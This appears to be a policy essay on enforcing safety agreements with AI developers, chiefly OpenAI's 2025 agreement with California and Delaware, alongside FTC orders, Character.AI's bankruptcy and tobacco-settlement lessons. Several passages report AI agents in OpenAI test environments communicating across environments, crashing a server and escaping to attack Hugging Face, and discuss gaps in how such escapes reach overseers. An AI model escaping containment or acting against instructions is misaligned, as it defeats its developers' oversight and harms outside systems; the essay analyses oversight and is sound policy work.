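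In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators replied that X is Twitter's legal successor and that Musk "knew what he was buying". Their argument is stronger. If replacing the responsible executives were enough to end an order, any company could escape one that way. X claims that it now has an excellent privacy program, which would be a good reason to end the order early, but independent assessments should establish whether it does.

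Meta is making nearly the opposite argument about who controls a settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the $5 billion privacy deal. Meta wants to stop the FTC from tightening that deal, whereas X wanted a court to loosen its own. A settlement should state who may change it and what they must first show, so that neither side can choose the forum it expects to favor it.

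The Supreme Court set the test for changing a federal court's decree in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). A party that wants a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and it usually can't rely on a change it anticipated when it signed. An AI settlement could therefore list the changes both sides expect, such as more capable models, cheaper training and competitors who release sooner. This would make it much harder for the developer to cite competition two years later as a reason to stop testing.

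### A change of government

The FTC canceled its order against the AI company Rytr after a year. Rytr sold AI writing tools, including one that generated customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that subscribers could use this tool to produce false reviews in bulk. In December of that year, it issued a final order banning Rytr from offering any such service. On December 22, 2025, under new leadership, the agency voted 2-0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy describes this as the first FTC action to carry out the AI Action Plan's instruction to review all of the agency's orders.

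The FTC said it canceled Rytr's order because the facts in its own complaint did not show a violation of the law and the order placed an undue burden on innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the agency in 2025, had already objected on the first ground in 2024, when he voted against the case because he thought a tool that could produce honest or dishonest reviews was not unlawful in itself. The order was therefore easy to challenge, and its cancellation doesn't mean that the FTC would drop a stronger one. But a 20-year order covers five presidential terms, and the FTC could cancel it in any of them without a judge's approval.

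The Rytr case is a reason to put more of the evidence into the settlement. An agency will find it harder to conclude that its complaint was baseless if the company has signed a detailed statement of what happened. Companies resist admissions because private plaintiffs can use them, but a developer might agree to a statement of facts without admitting a violation. OpenAI has already published much of what happened at Hugging Face, so it would have less to lose from signing such a statement.

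Adding enforcers offers stronger protection. When the Justice Department settled with Live Nation mid-trial, most of the states continued the case and won. An AI settlement could let each participating state enforce every term independently. It could also require most of those states to consent before anyone ends the settlement early. In return, the developer would probably ask for something like a single monitor and a single court, so that it doesn't have to answer the same question separately for each state.

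Entering the settlement in court also helps, because the parties then need a judge's approval to end it and opponents get a chance to object. But this protection is limited, as judges approved the HPE and Boeing deals despite serious objections.

TechFreedom, a think tank critical of the FTC's power over companies, proposes general rules for consent decrees that would stay the same when the agency's leadership changes. It wants those rules mainly because it thinks the FTC coerces companies into settling. Stable rules would also protect a good settlement from a hostile administration, but that administration could repeal the rules, so they would slow a reversal more than prevent it.

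### Sale and insolvency

A company's promises can also lapse when it sells its business. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit blamed one of its chatbots for a child's suicide. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell its assets.

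Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The states also wanted protection for users' private conversations, including some in which children discussed their mental health. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set. By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data on the proposed terms.

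The auction ended on December 2. An investment company called Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million for the service, including its brand, apps and AI models, and Disney offered $20 million, partly for a license to some of the technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Character.AI's chief executive said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. The buyer was at most a month old (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026), so it had no record to support that assurance. The court scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8 on whether to approve the sale, and the judge could still write protections into the approval.

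Because Character.AI had adopted its limits voluntarily, the states had no promise to enforce against the buyer. A binding settlement would have helped them, but it might not have survived the sale either. Bankruptcy courts can approve sales of assets "free and clear" of other people's interests. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let American Airlines buy the assets of TWA, a bankrupt competitor, without honoring the travel vouchers that TWA had promised flight attendants in a discrimination settlement.

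A safety duty is more likely to survive bankruptcy than a promise of free flights. The same appeals court held in 1993 that a bankrupt company, Torwico Electronics, could not treat a state's order to clean up ongoing pollution as an ordinary debt. An attorney general could argue that a duty to keep a dangerous model secure resembles the cleanup order, and the argument would be stronger if a court had already imposed the duty in an order meant to protect the public. A memorandum of understanding looks more like a contract, which a bankrupt company can often stop performing, leaving the other side with a claim for money.

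Bankruptcy also weakens deterrence, because a company can't pay more than it has. Character.AI's assets brought in roughly $52 million, and any state penalty would have competed with other creditors' claims. OpenAI is in no comparable danger, but even a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not pay for the worst accidents that safety commitments are meant to prevent.

A frontier developer is more likely to sell a division or license a model than to go bankrupt, and an ordinary successor clause may not cover a license. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders without buying the company. A duty that binds only a "successor" might have missed that deal, and it might miss Disney's license too. The clause should follow the model:

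> The company may not sell, license or otherwise hand over the weights of a covered model until the recipient has agreed in writing to meet these terms. The company must give the attorney general 60 days' notice of any such transfer.

With 60 days' notice, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a transfer to a buyer that had no security staff. The clause wouldn't prevent key employees from leaving to build a similar model elsewhere, as Character.AI's founders were free to do at Google. A developer that releases its weights publicly couldn't comply, because it can't collect a signature from everyone who downloads them. For such a model, the settlement would have to impose its conditions before release.

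## OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California and Delaware, one year on

The promises OpenAI made in October 2025 are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a negotiated agreement can constrain a frontier AI developer. The attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded them in exchange for not opposing a change in OpenAI's corporate structure. Neither state had sued, and no judge reviewed the terms.

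Both states had a say because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

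In December 2024, OpenAI proposed moving its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no control over that company. The California and Delaware attorneys general objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. After months of negotiation over the details, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the outcome, saying the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

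The two states had unusually strong bargaining power because OpenAI needed the new structure to raise money and eventually sell shares to the public, and either state could have sued to delay it. Most of that power disappeared once the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* reports that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later. A judge would now be very reluctant to undo a structure that investors have relied on.

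### What OpenAI promised

The California Attorney General (2025) published California's version, a memorandum of understanding with 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's statement of no objection contains most of the same promises. In the table, "the company" means the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and "SSC" means the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI promised | Who could notice a breach |
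| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Someone who knows why the directors decided as they did |
| 9 | The SSC stays with the nonprofit and gets a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | The attorney general, who receives the contract |
| 10 | The SSC's chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information | The chair |
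| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | Members of the SSC |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Anyone who compares the two boards |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | Anyone |
| 18 | Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and nonprofit directors twice a year | The attorney general |
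| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in its own voting rights | The attorney general, and often investors |

Nearly all of these terms change who makes a decision or what the decision-makers may consider, which suits an area where technical rules go out of date quickly. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so it could outlast a 20-year FTC order.

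Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, lists paragraph 8 first among the gains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Under ordinary corporate law, the directors of a public benefit corporation balance its purpose against shareholders' interests. Paragraph 8 excludes shareholders' interests from that balance on safety issues.

A breach of paragraph 8 would be very hard to prove because it depends on motive, as Live Nation's promise not to punish venues did. A director who wants an early release can sincerely argue that AGI will benefit humanity only if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, an argument based on the mission that also favors profit. Paragraph 8 also applies to directors, whereas engineers and managers make most daily decisions about testing. And it covers only safety and security, so directors may still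 put shareholders first when deciding which laws OpenAI lobbies for.

The SSC's powers are clearer, but they predate the agreement. Under paragraph 11, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, which the nonprofit's board had defined in a September 2024 resolution. Keeping the committee was a real gain over OpenAI's original proposal, which gave the nonprofit no role in safety. The main change from how OpenAI already worked is that the committee became harder to weaken, since the nonprofit must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority.

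OpenAI has not published the 2024 resolution or the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, so outsiders don't know what counts as a "safety and security" action. The term could cover only the release of new models, or it could also cover decisions to run a risky hacking test or sell models to the military.

The nonprofit's other main power is to appoint the company's directors. It can also dismiss them, but other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. Investors could use that vote against directors they think care too much about the mission. The nonprofit's appointment power comes from a special class of stock, which its board can choose to give up.

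The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favor speed. It received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could influence the SSC when it decides whether to release a model.

### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement has no independent safety monitor. Paragraph 20 lets California hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. It doesn't cover the expense of hiring an engineer to examine a test environment.

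The agreement sets no penalties. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the state court in San Francisco, where California would have to prove a breach and win an order. OpenAI would be in contempt only if it then disobeyed that order. Paragraph 22 made California's consent conditional on OpenAI having disclosed every material fact. If the state found that OpenAI had hidden something, it could try to reopen the deal, but that threat was strongest before the investors' money arrived.

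The agreement's 28 paragraphs set no technical standards. They do not specify a test, require OpenAI to isolate its agents, or set a deadline for reporting an agent's escape. In paragraph 12, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but it names no measures, so it could satisfy this promise with almost any safety program.

Another gap is that the memorandum defines the parties as the attorney general and the nonprofit, yet several paragraphs describe what the company will do, such as publishing the annual report. The company could argue that California can't enforce those paragraphs against it directly. California would answer that the nonprofit controls the company and must make it comply. A future settlement could avoid the dispute by having every entity sign.

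The attorneys general had reasons for these omissions. They were supervising a charity, and charity law mainly concerns who controls the assets and for what purpose. They were also negotiating nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI could have dismissed detailed terms on containing agents as speculative.

### The safety committee's record

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to a report by Not For Private Gain (2026) that quotes the transcript, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. Kolter said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted.

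Kolter was under oath, though OpenAI had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit was really in charge. His testimony shows that the SSC is more than a formality, but it is much weaker evidence that the agreement made a difference. The public doesn't know when the two delays happened, how long they lasted or what prompted them. The committee had its current powers a year before the agreement, so one or both delays could have happened before it was signed.

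The lack of resistance is also ambiguous. Managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may ask for delays only when managers already expect them or when waiting would do the company little harm. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the date and length of each delay and the general type of risk behind it, which would reveal few secrets.

The SSC had several chances to intervene before the Hugging Face attack, if it knew what was happening. Not For Private Gain reports that an OpenAI team noticed in May that agents in separate test environments were communicating. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about any of these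 events.

The agreement did not guarantee that anyone would tell the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when an agent escaped. Paragraph 10 entitles the SSC's chair to safety information that the company's board receives. If managers don't tell the board something, that paragraph gives the chair no right to hear it. The resolution quoted in paragraph 9 lets the committee oversee "model development and deployment", which should include tests of unreleased models, but the committee can't oversee tests it doesn't know about. One extra sentence requiring staff to notify the SSC within a day of an agent's escape would have been more useful here than the power to halt a release, because OpenAI wasn't releasing the models involved.

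After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. The company also paused some work on its next model, Astra, because the model was approaching OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and on August 28 it restarted its largest training run. Outsiders don't know whether the SSC ordered the pause or approved the restart. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI could say whether the SSC saw any such assessment before the release.

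The SSC gained a new source of information in November, when OpenAI began its embedded assessments. Transluce, one of the assessors, will give the committee its complete findings. OpenAI set up the program voluntarily, and the agreement would not prevent OpenAI from ending it.

The members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any dedicated staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run grant programs and general operations, and had no chief executive as of September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the SSC, but his answer is hard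 to reconcile with a nonprofit that checks the company's work.

Apollo Research assigned six people to one set of questions in its OpenAI pilot, and the SSC has to cover every model. The nonprofit could afford to hire specialists for this work. OpenAI says the nonprofit plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year on medical research, AI resilience and other programs. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost 1% of that.

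The nonprofit might not have to pay them. Paragraph 13 requires the company to provide, without charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the nonprofit's board decides, and nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI's first year under the deal, is wrong to say that the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly.

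### The second director, the public report and the meetings

Paragraph 14 is the best example of a term that probably changed what OpenAI did. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two new directors, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. That left Kolter as the only director who served on just the nonprofit's board. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board.

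The *Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, since OpenAI was under heavy criticism over the Hugging Face attack. That may explain why OpenAI chose Christiano. But it had to appoint someone by late October, and its July appointments suggest that it was in no hurry to make the boards more independent of each other.

OpenAI may not have met California's wording, which calls for "at least one current" nonprofit director. That could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. The *Report Card*, though hostile to OpenAI, counts the promise as kept.

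The two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board have limited practical effect, because the other nine still sit on both boards and can outvote them. But the two can ask for documents and insist that the minutes record their objections, and those minutes would help an attorney general who later tried to prove a breach of paragraph 8.

The annual report had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September, and it seems not to have come out by early December, about five weeks after the anniversary. OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year can't be ready until the year is over. The memorandum sets no deadline beyond "at least annually", so a delay of a few weeks is a weak basis for alleging a breach.

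A more serious problem is that paragraph 17 doesn't say what the report must contain. The Fletcher School notes that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the benefits and harms the company causes. Paragraph 17 still goes further than Delaware's default rule, which requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. But OpenAI could comply with a report that covers only benefits, such as medical research and free ChatGPT access.

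Not For Private Gain lists eight topics that the report should cover. The most useful for judging safety are the wording of the SSC's approval right, how staff informed the SSC about incidents, and the SSC's staffing and budget. The attorneys general could have written such a list into paragraph 17 with little burden on OpenAI.

Under paragraph 18, OpenAI should meet with the attorney general's office at least six times a year if the office asks, with company executives attending four meetings and nonprofit directors attending two. Neither side has published how often they met or what they discussed. OpenAI also promised to provide "timely information about its operations" before the meetings. Yet Bonta's office later had to subpoena OpenAI about its escaped agents, so any meetings did not give California the details it wanted about the most serious safety failure of the year.

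### How the critics and OpenAI judge the first year

Not For Private Gain's September report grades 20 promises one by one:

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California, SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | SSC's approval right, meetings with the attorney general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
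| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, resources for the nonprofit, independent directors |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | Board committees, second nonprofit-only director, public report |

Christiano's appointment would move one promise from the last row to the first. "Presumed compliant" usually means that outsiders have seen no sign of a breach and have no way to check. By this count, the public could confirm only six of the 20 promises after a year. Four of the six concern corporate basics such as the location of the headquarters and the text of the mission, and confirmation of the promise about halting releases depends on a single witness.

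The coalition is not neutral. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote its report, is also a lawyer for the nonprofits that want a court to block frontier AI development (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But the report credits OpenAI where possible and finds no outright breach.

Its verdict on resources is the easiest to defend of the three "potentially noncompliant" verdicts. The company must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and part-time directors who oversee every model probably need staff. But the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree, and the public doesn't know what the board has asked for or what the company has provided.

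The other two verdicts are harsher than the wording of the agreement supports. The report infers from the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that the company may not have put the mission first. But directors who never heard about a dangerous test can't have weighed profit against its risks. And paragraph 15 lets the company's board decide which of its directors are independent. The critics have found a real weakness in both cases, but it lies mostly in the terms the attorneys general accepted.

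Independence is the clearer example. According to Not For Private Gain, Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. These ties show how little protection the word "independent" offers when the board applies its own test, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision.

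The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It is more critical on safety, accusing OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams. The first accusation refers to OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, which Gioino (2026) also describes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

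This change probably did not breach the agreement. Paragraph 3 protects the mission stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The word seems to have been dropped only from the shorter mission statement that charities include in their tax filings. Delaware's announcement described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and graded that promise as kept.

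The *Report Card*'s claim that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring also needs correcting. Two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were gone by the end of 2024, before the restructuring, and the *Report Card* says elsewhere that the four closures took roughly two years. OpenAI did break up its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, but the agreement didn't require it to keep any particular team.

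OpenAI defends itself by pointing to what it has done since July. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for stronger state rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. These steps may well reduce risk, and they show how OpenAI responds to a public failure. But because the agreement required none of them, they are little evidence of whether OpenAI's promises constrained it.

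Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, is skeptical of this approach. She compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. If she is right, an agreement that mainly changes who decides will achieve little. The SSC's two delays are evidence against the strongest version of her argument, because a committee that always put revenue first would not have requested them. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the delays hurt OpenAI, which nobody outside the company knows.

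### Why California sued on other grounds

When California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, OpenAI had already promised in its 2025 agreement with him to put its mission ahead of profit on safety. He does not appear to have sued to enforce that agreement. The complaint's cover cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not charity law or a breach of the agreement, and its introduction does not mention the agreement. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, also presents it as a case about OpenAI misleading and endangering the public.

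California could still use the agreement to support its case, by citing it as one of the assurances that misled the public or by arguing that a breach of it was also an unfair business practice. But California does not seem to have needed the agreement to bring its main claims. Florida has no such agreement with OpenAI, and PPC Land reports that Florida also sued over deceptive practices and public nuisance.

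Some of California's accusations come close to alleging a breach of paragraph 8. The complaint describes an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". To prove a breach, California would need minutes, emails or testimony showing that the company's directors considered profit when they made a safety decision, and OpenAI has resisted giving it even much less than that. For a claim that OpenAI misled the public, California can start with statements the company has already published.

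The other laws also offer better remedies. The Unfair Competition Law provides civil penalties, however small, and under the nuisance claim a judge can order OpenAI to remove the danger. Enforcing the memorandum would get California an order to comply with it, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to contain or monitor its agents. Under the other laws, California can also sue the company directly, without first resolving whether the company is bound by promises that only the nonprofit signed.

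Any penalty the nonprofit pays as a defendant would come from the charitable assets that the 2025 agreement was meant to protect. California may gain more from an order against both the nonprofit and the company it controls, because neither could then say that the other was responsible.

California's choice of claims suggests that the agreement is poorly suited to responding to an accident. The agreement governs who may stop a release, but the accident happened during testing, among staff whom the agreement barely mentions. The choice is not proof that the agreement failed, because paragraph 23 preserves each side's rights in other litigation and prosecutors usually plead the claims they find easiest to prove.

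A settlement of the new case could fill these gaps without replacing the old terms. OpenAI's company and nonprofit could both sign it, and a judge could enter it as a consent decree. It could require staff to report every escape to the SSC and the attorney general within a fixed time. It could also guarantee the SSC a minimum number of full-time specialists who don't report to the company's managers, and have an outside monitor check the test environments. OpenAI has asked Newsom to make audits a legal requirement, so it would find it awkward to reject independent checks altogether.

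## Telling a change in safety practice from a change in paperwork

OpenAI could hire specialists for its safety committee, publish its annual report and tell the attorney general about every escaped agent, but still run its tests much as it did before July 2026. Companies in other industries have often met formal requirements without changing much in practice, and researchers have studied why for decades.

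### How compliance becomes cosmetic

American law often punishes a company less if it has an effective compliance program. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that this rewards programs that only look effective. Courts and regulators can easily see whether a company has a code of conduct, training courses and a compliance officer, but they struggle to judge whether any of these prevents misconduct. A company that profits from breaking a rule can therefore copy the visible parts of a good program, receive the lighter penalty and keep breaking the rule.

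Breaking the rule may be profitable because penalties are low or the authorities rarely detect a breach. Krawiec adds that the managers who benefit from misconduct may bear few of the consequences when it is discovered. At an AI developer, for example, a manager could win a promotion for a quick launch and leave the company before a skipped test caused problems.

Krawiec also compares legal rules to incomplete contracts, which leave gaps for the parties to fill in later. Companies and their compliance lawyers fill many of these gaps, and they have the greatest stake in how it is done. An authority can therefore negotiate strict terms that lose much of their value over the next few years. She does not claim that negotiated rules always fail, and she accepts that most managers sincerely want to obey the law.

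Compliance can become cosmetic even without bad faith. In 1992, the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happened after the Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to decide what counted as discrimination and how to measure their own compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. Many created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures because they displayed a commitment to the law whether or not hiring changed. She later found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

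OpenAI had a similar freedom to interpret its own rules in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking of safety policies, reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement before the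 release.

Symbolic structures don't always stay symbolic, though. Edelman also observed that the people who staff these offices become influential in deciding what compliance means inside the company. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, who studied 708 American workplaces over three decades, reported in 2006 that management became more diverse most consistently after employers made particular people responsible for diversity, for example through a committee or a full-time post. Training courses did much less. (Employers that created such posts may have cared more to begin with.)

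A safety office created for show could develop in the same way. Its staff would read the logs, some would take the job seriously, and their written objections could end up in court. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has already asked for two delays. PwC's assessments of Facebook never had that kind of influence, probably because PwC tested only the controls that management described. Negotiators who can't prevent symbolic offices can at least insist that someone in them has the authority to say no.

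### What tobacco companies did after 1998

A company can also keep a promise completely while moving the banned activity somewhere else. The 1998 settlement between 46 states and the largest US tobacco companies is a good case for studying this, because the FTC has collected data on the companies' marketing budgets for decades.

*Harmful Marketing* recounts that the cigarette companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and public transport, using cartoon characters and targeting people under 18. They also gave up branded merchandise and paid product placement in films and television. The FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) shows how their spending changed. Its figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the amounts per pack are calculated from its sales data.

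| Marketing | 1998 | 1999 | 2003 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoor and public transport | $335 million | $59 million | $33 million | $3 million |
| Magazines | $281 million | $377 million | $156 million | $5 million |
| Advertising in stores | $291 million | $329 million | $166 million | $37 million |
| All marketing | $6.7 billion | $8.2 billion | $15.1 billion | $8.0 billion |
| All marketing, per pack sold | 29 cents | 40 cents | 84 cents | 92 cents |

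The companies clearly kept the billboard promise, since spending on outdoor and transport advertising fell by 82% in a year. Yet their total marketing spending more than doubled in five years. Money moved from billboards and transport advertising can explain only a small part of that increase, because the old budget for both was $335 million and total spending rose by $8.4 billion. Most of the 2003 total went to discounts on cigarettes, which came to $10.8 billion. The companies had a new reason to offer discounts because they had raised prices to pay for the settlement and states had raised taxes. The CDC, the federal public health agency, points out that young people are sensitive to price, so discounts can still undermine the settlement's purpose.

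Displacement into shops is easier to see. Wakefield, Terry and colleagues (2000), in *Changes at the Point-of-Sale for Tobacco Following the 1999 Tobacco Billboard Ban*, sent observers to 3,464 stores, some before the billboards had to come down on April 24, 1999, and the rest afterward. Before that date 43% of stores had cigarette promotions, and after it 52% did. The share offering a gift with a purchase rose from 4% to 9%. The study had no comparison group, and store marketing had been growing for a decade, so the ban may explain only part of the increase. The FTC's figures point the same way: in 1999 the companies added $39 million to their spending on store advertising and cut $276 million from outdoor and transport advertising. (The FTC counts gifts and discounts separately.)

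The ban on targeting minors was the vaguest term, and at first it did little. In Senate testimony, King (2002) described a study of 15 cigarette brands in 38 magazines. For 11 of the brands, more than two-thirds of people aged 12 to 17 still had at least one opportunity to see an advertisement two years after the settlement. A separate University of Chicago study found that the companies had exploited inconsistencies between the ban and the government's definition of a youth magazine, according to UChicago Medicine's *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement* (2002).

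The vague term became more effective later, so an official who had judged the ban after two years would have been too pessimistic. Philip Morris stopped advertising in magazines with many young readers in September 2000, under pressure over its compliance. California sued R.J. Reynolds for continuing to advertise in them, a judge ruled against the company in 2002, and an appeals court upheld the finding of a breach in 2004. By 2008 young people's exposure to tobacco advertising in magazines had declined, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Tobacco companies target youths with magazine advertising and marketing of smokeless tobacco* (2008).

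Smoking in films fell even more sharply. Morgenstern, Stoolmiller and colleagues (2016), in *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies affect how...*, timed the smoking in 2,134 popular films. The average smoking scene shrank from 81 seconds in 1999 to 19 seconds in 2000 and stayed about that short. The share of films with any smoking fell more gradually, from 79% in 1999 to 41% in 2011, while campaigners were also pressing the studios.

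The study suggests that the scenes became shorter because paid placement ended. But since 1989 the companies had told the FTC that they spent nothing on endorsements, a category that now includes product placement. Either they had paid in ways they did not report, or something else shortened the scenes. The drop is also surprisingly sudden, given that films take a year or two to make and reach cinemas at different times.

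In the main national school survey, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* describes the settlement as the start of a period in which several policies changed. Higher prices probably caused much of this decline, so the settlement may have reduced smoking more by raising the price of each pack than by limiting advertising.

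Displacement would be easy at an AI developer. If a settlement requires safety tests before every public release, the developer can keep its most capable model for internal use. If the settlement restricts hacking tests, researchers can run similar exercises during training. A developer can also avoid a test by treating a new model as an old one. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said its evaluation of the older model still applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents, so Gallagher inferred that the update had already been running on the new model. Google says it had done additional safety tests before the launch.

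Measuring only the conduct that a settlement restricts would miss shifts to similar conduct that it doesn't restrict. King warned that magazines accounted for less than 5% of tobacco marketing budgets and that outsiders monitored little of the rest. A monitor at an AI developer should therefore track both compliance with each term and a total, such as the hours that agents spend with access to outside systems for any purpose.

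### The baseline a settlement has to beat

A settlement has to add to what AI companies would do anyway. Sixteen of them had already signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on risks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but only 17% fits the scores it describes.)

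These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did, so a cosmetic program could satisfy them. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it got a zero. A company that made no audio or images could get full marks for labeling them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

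The study also has no measurement from before the commitments, so it can't show that they changed anything. Companies in the first group to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, those companies mostly promised the White House what they were already doing.

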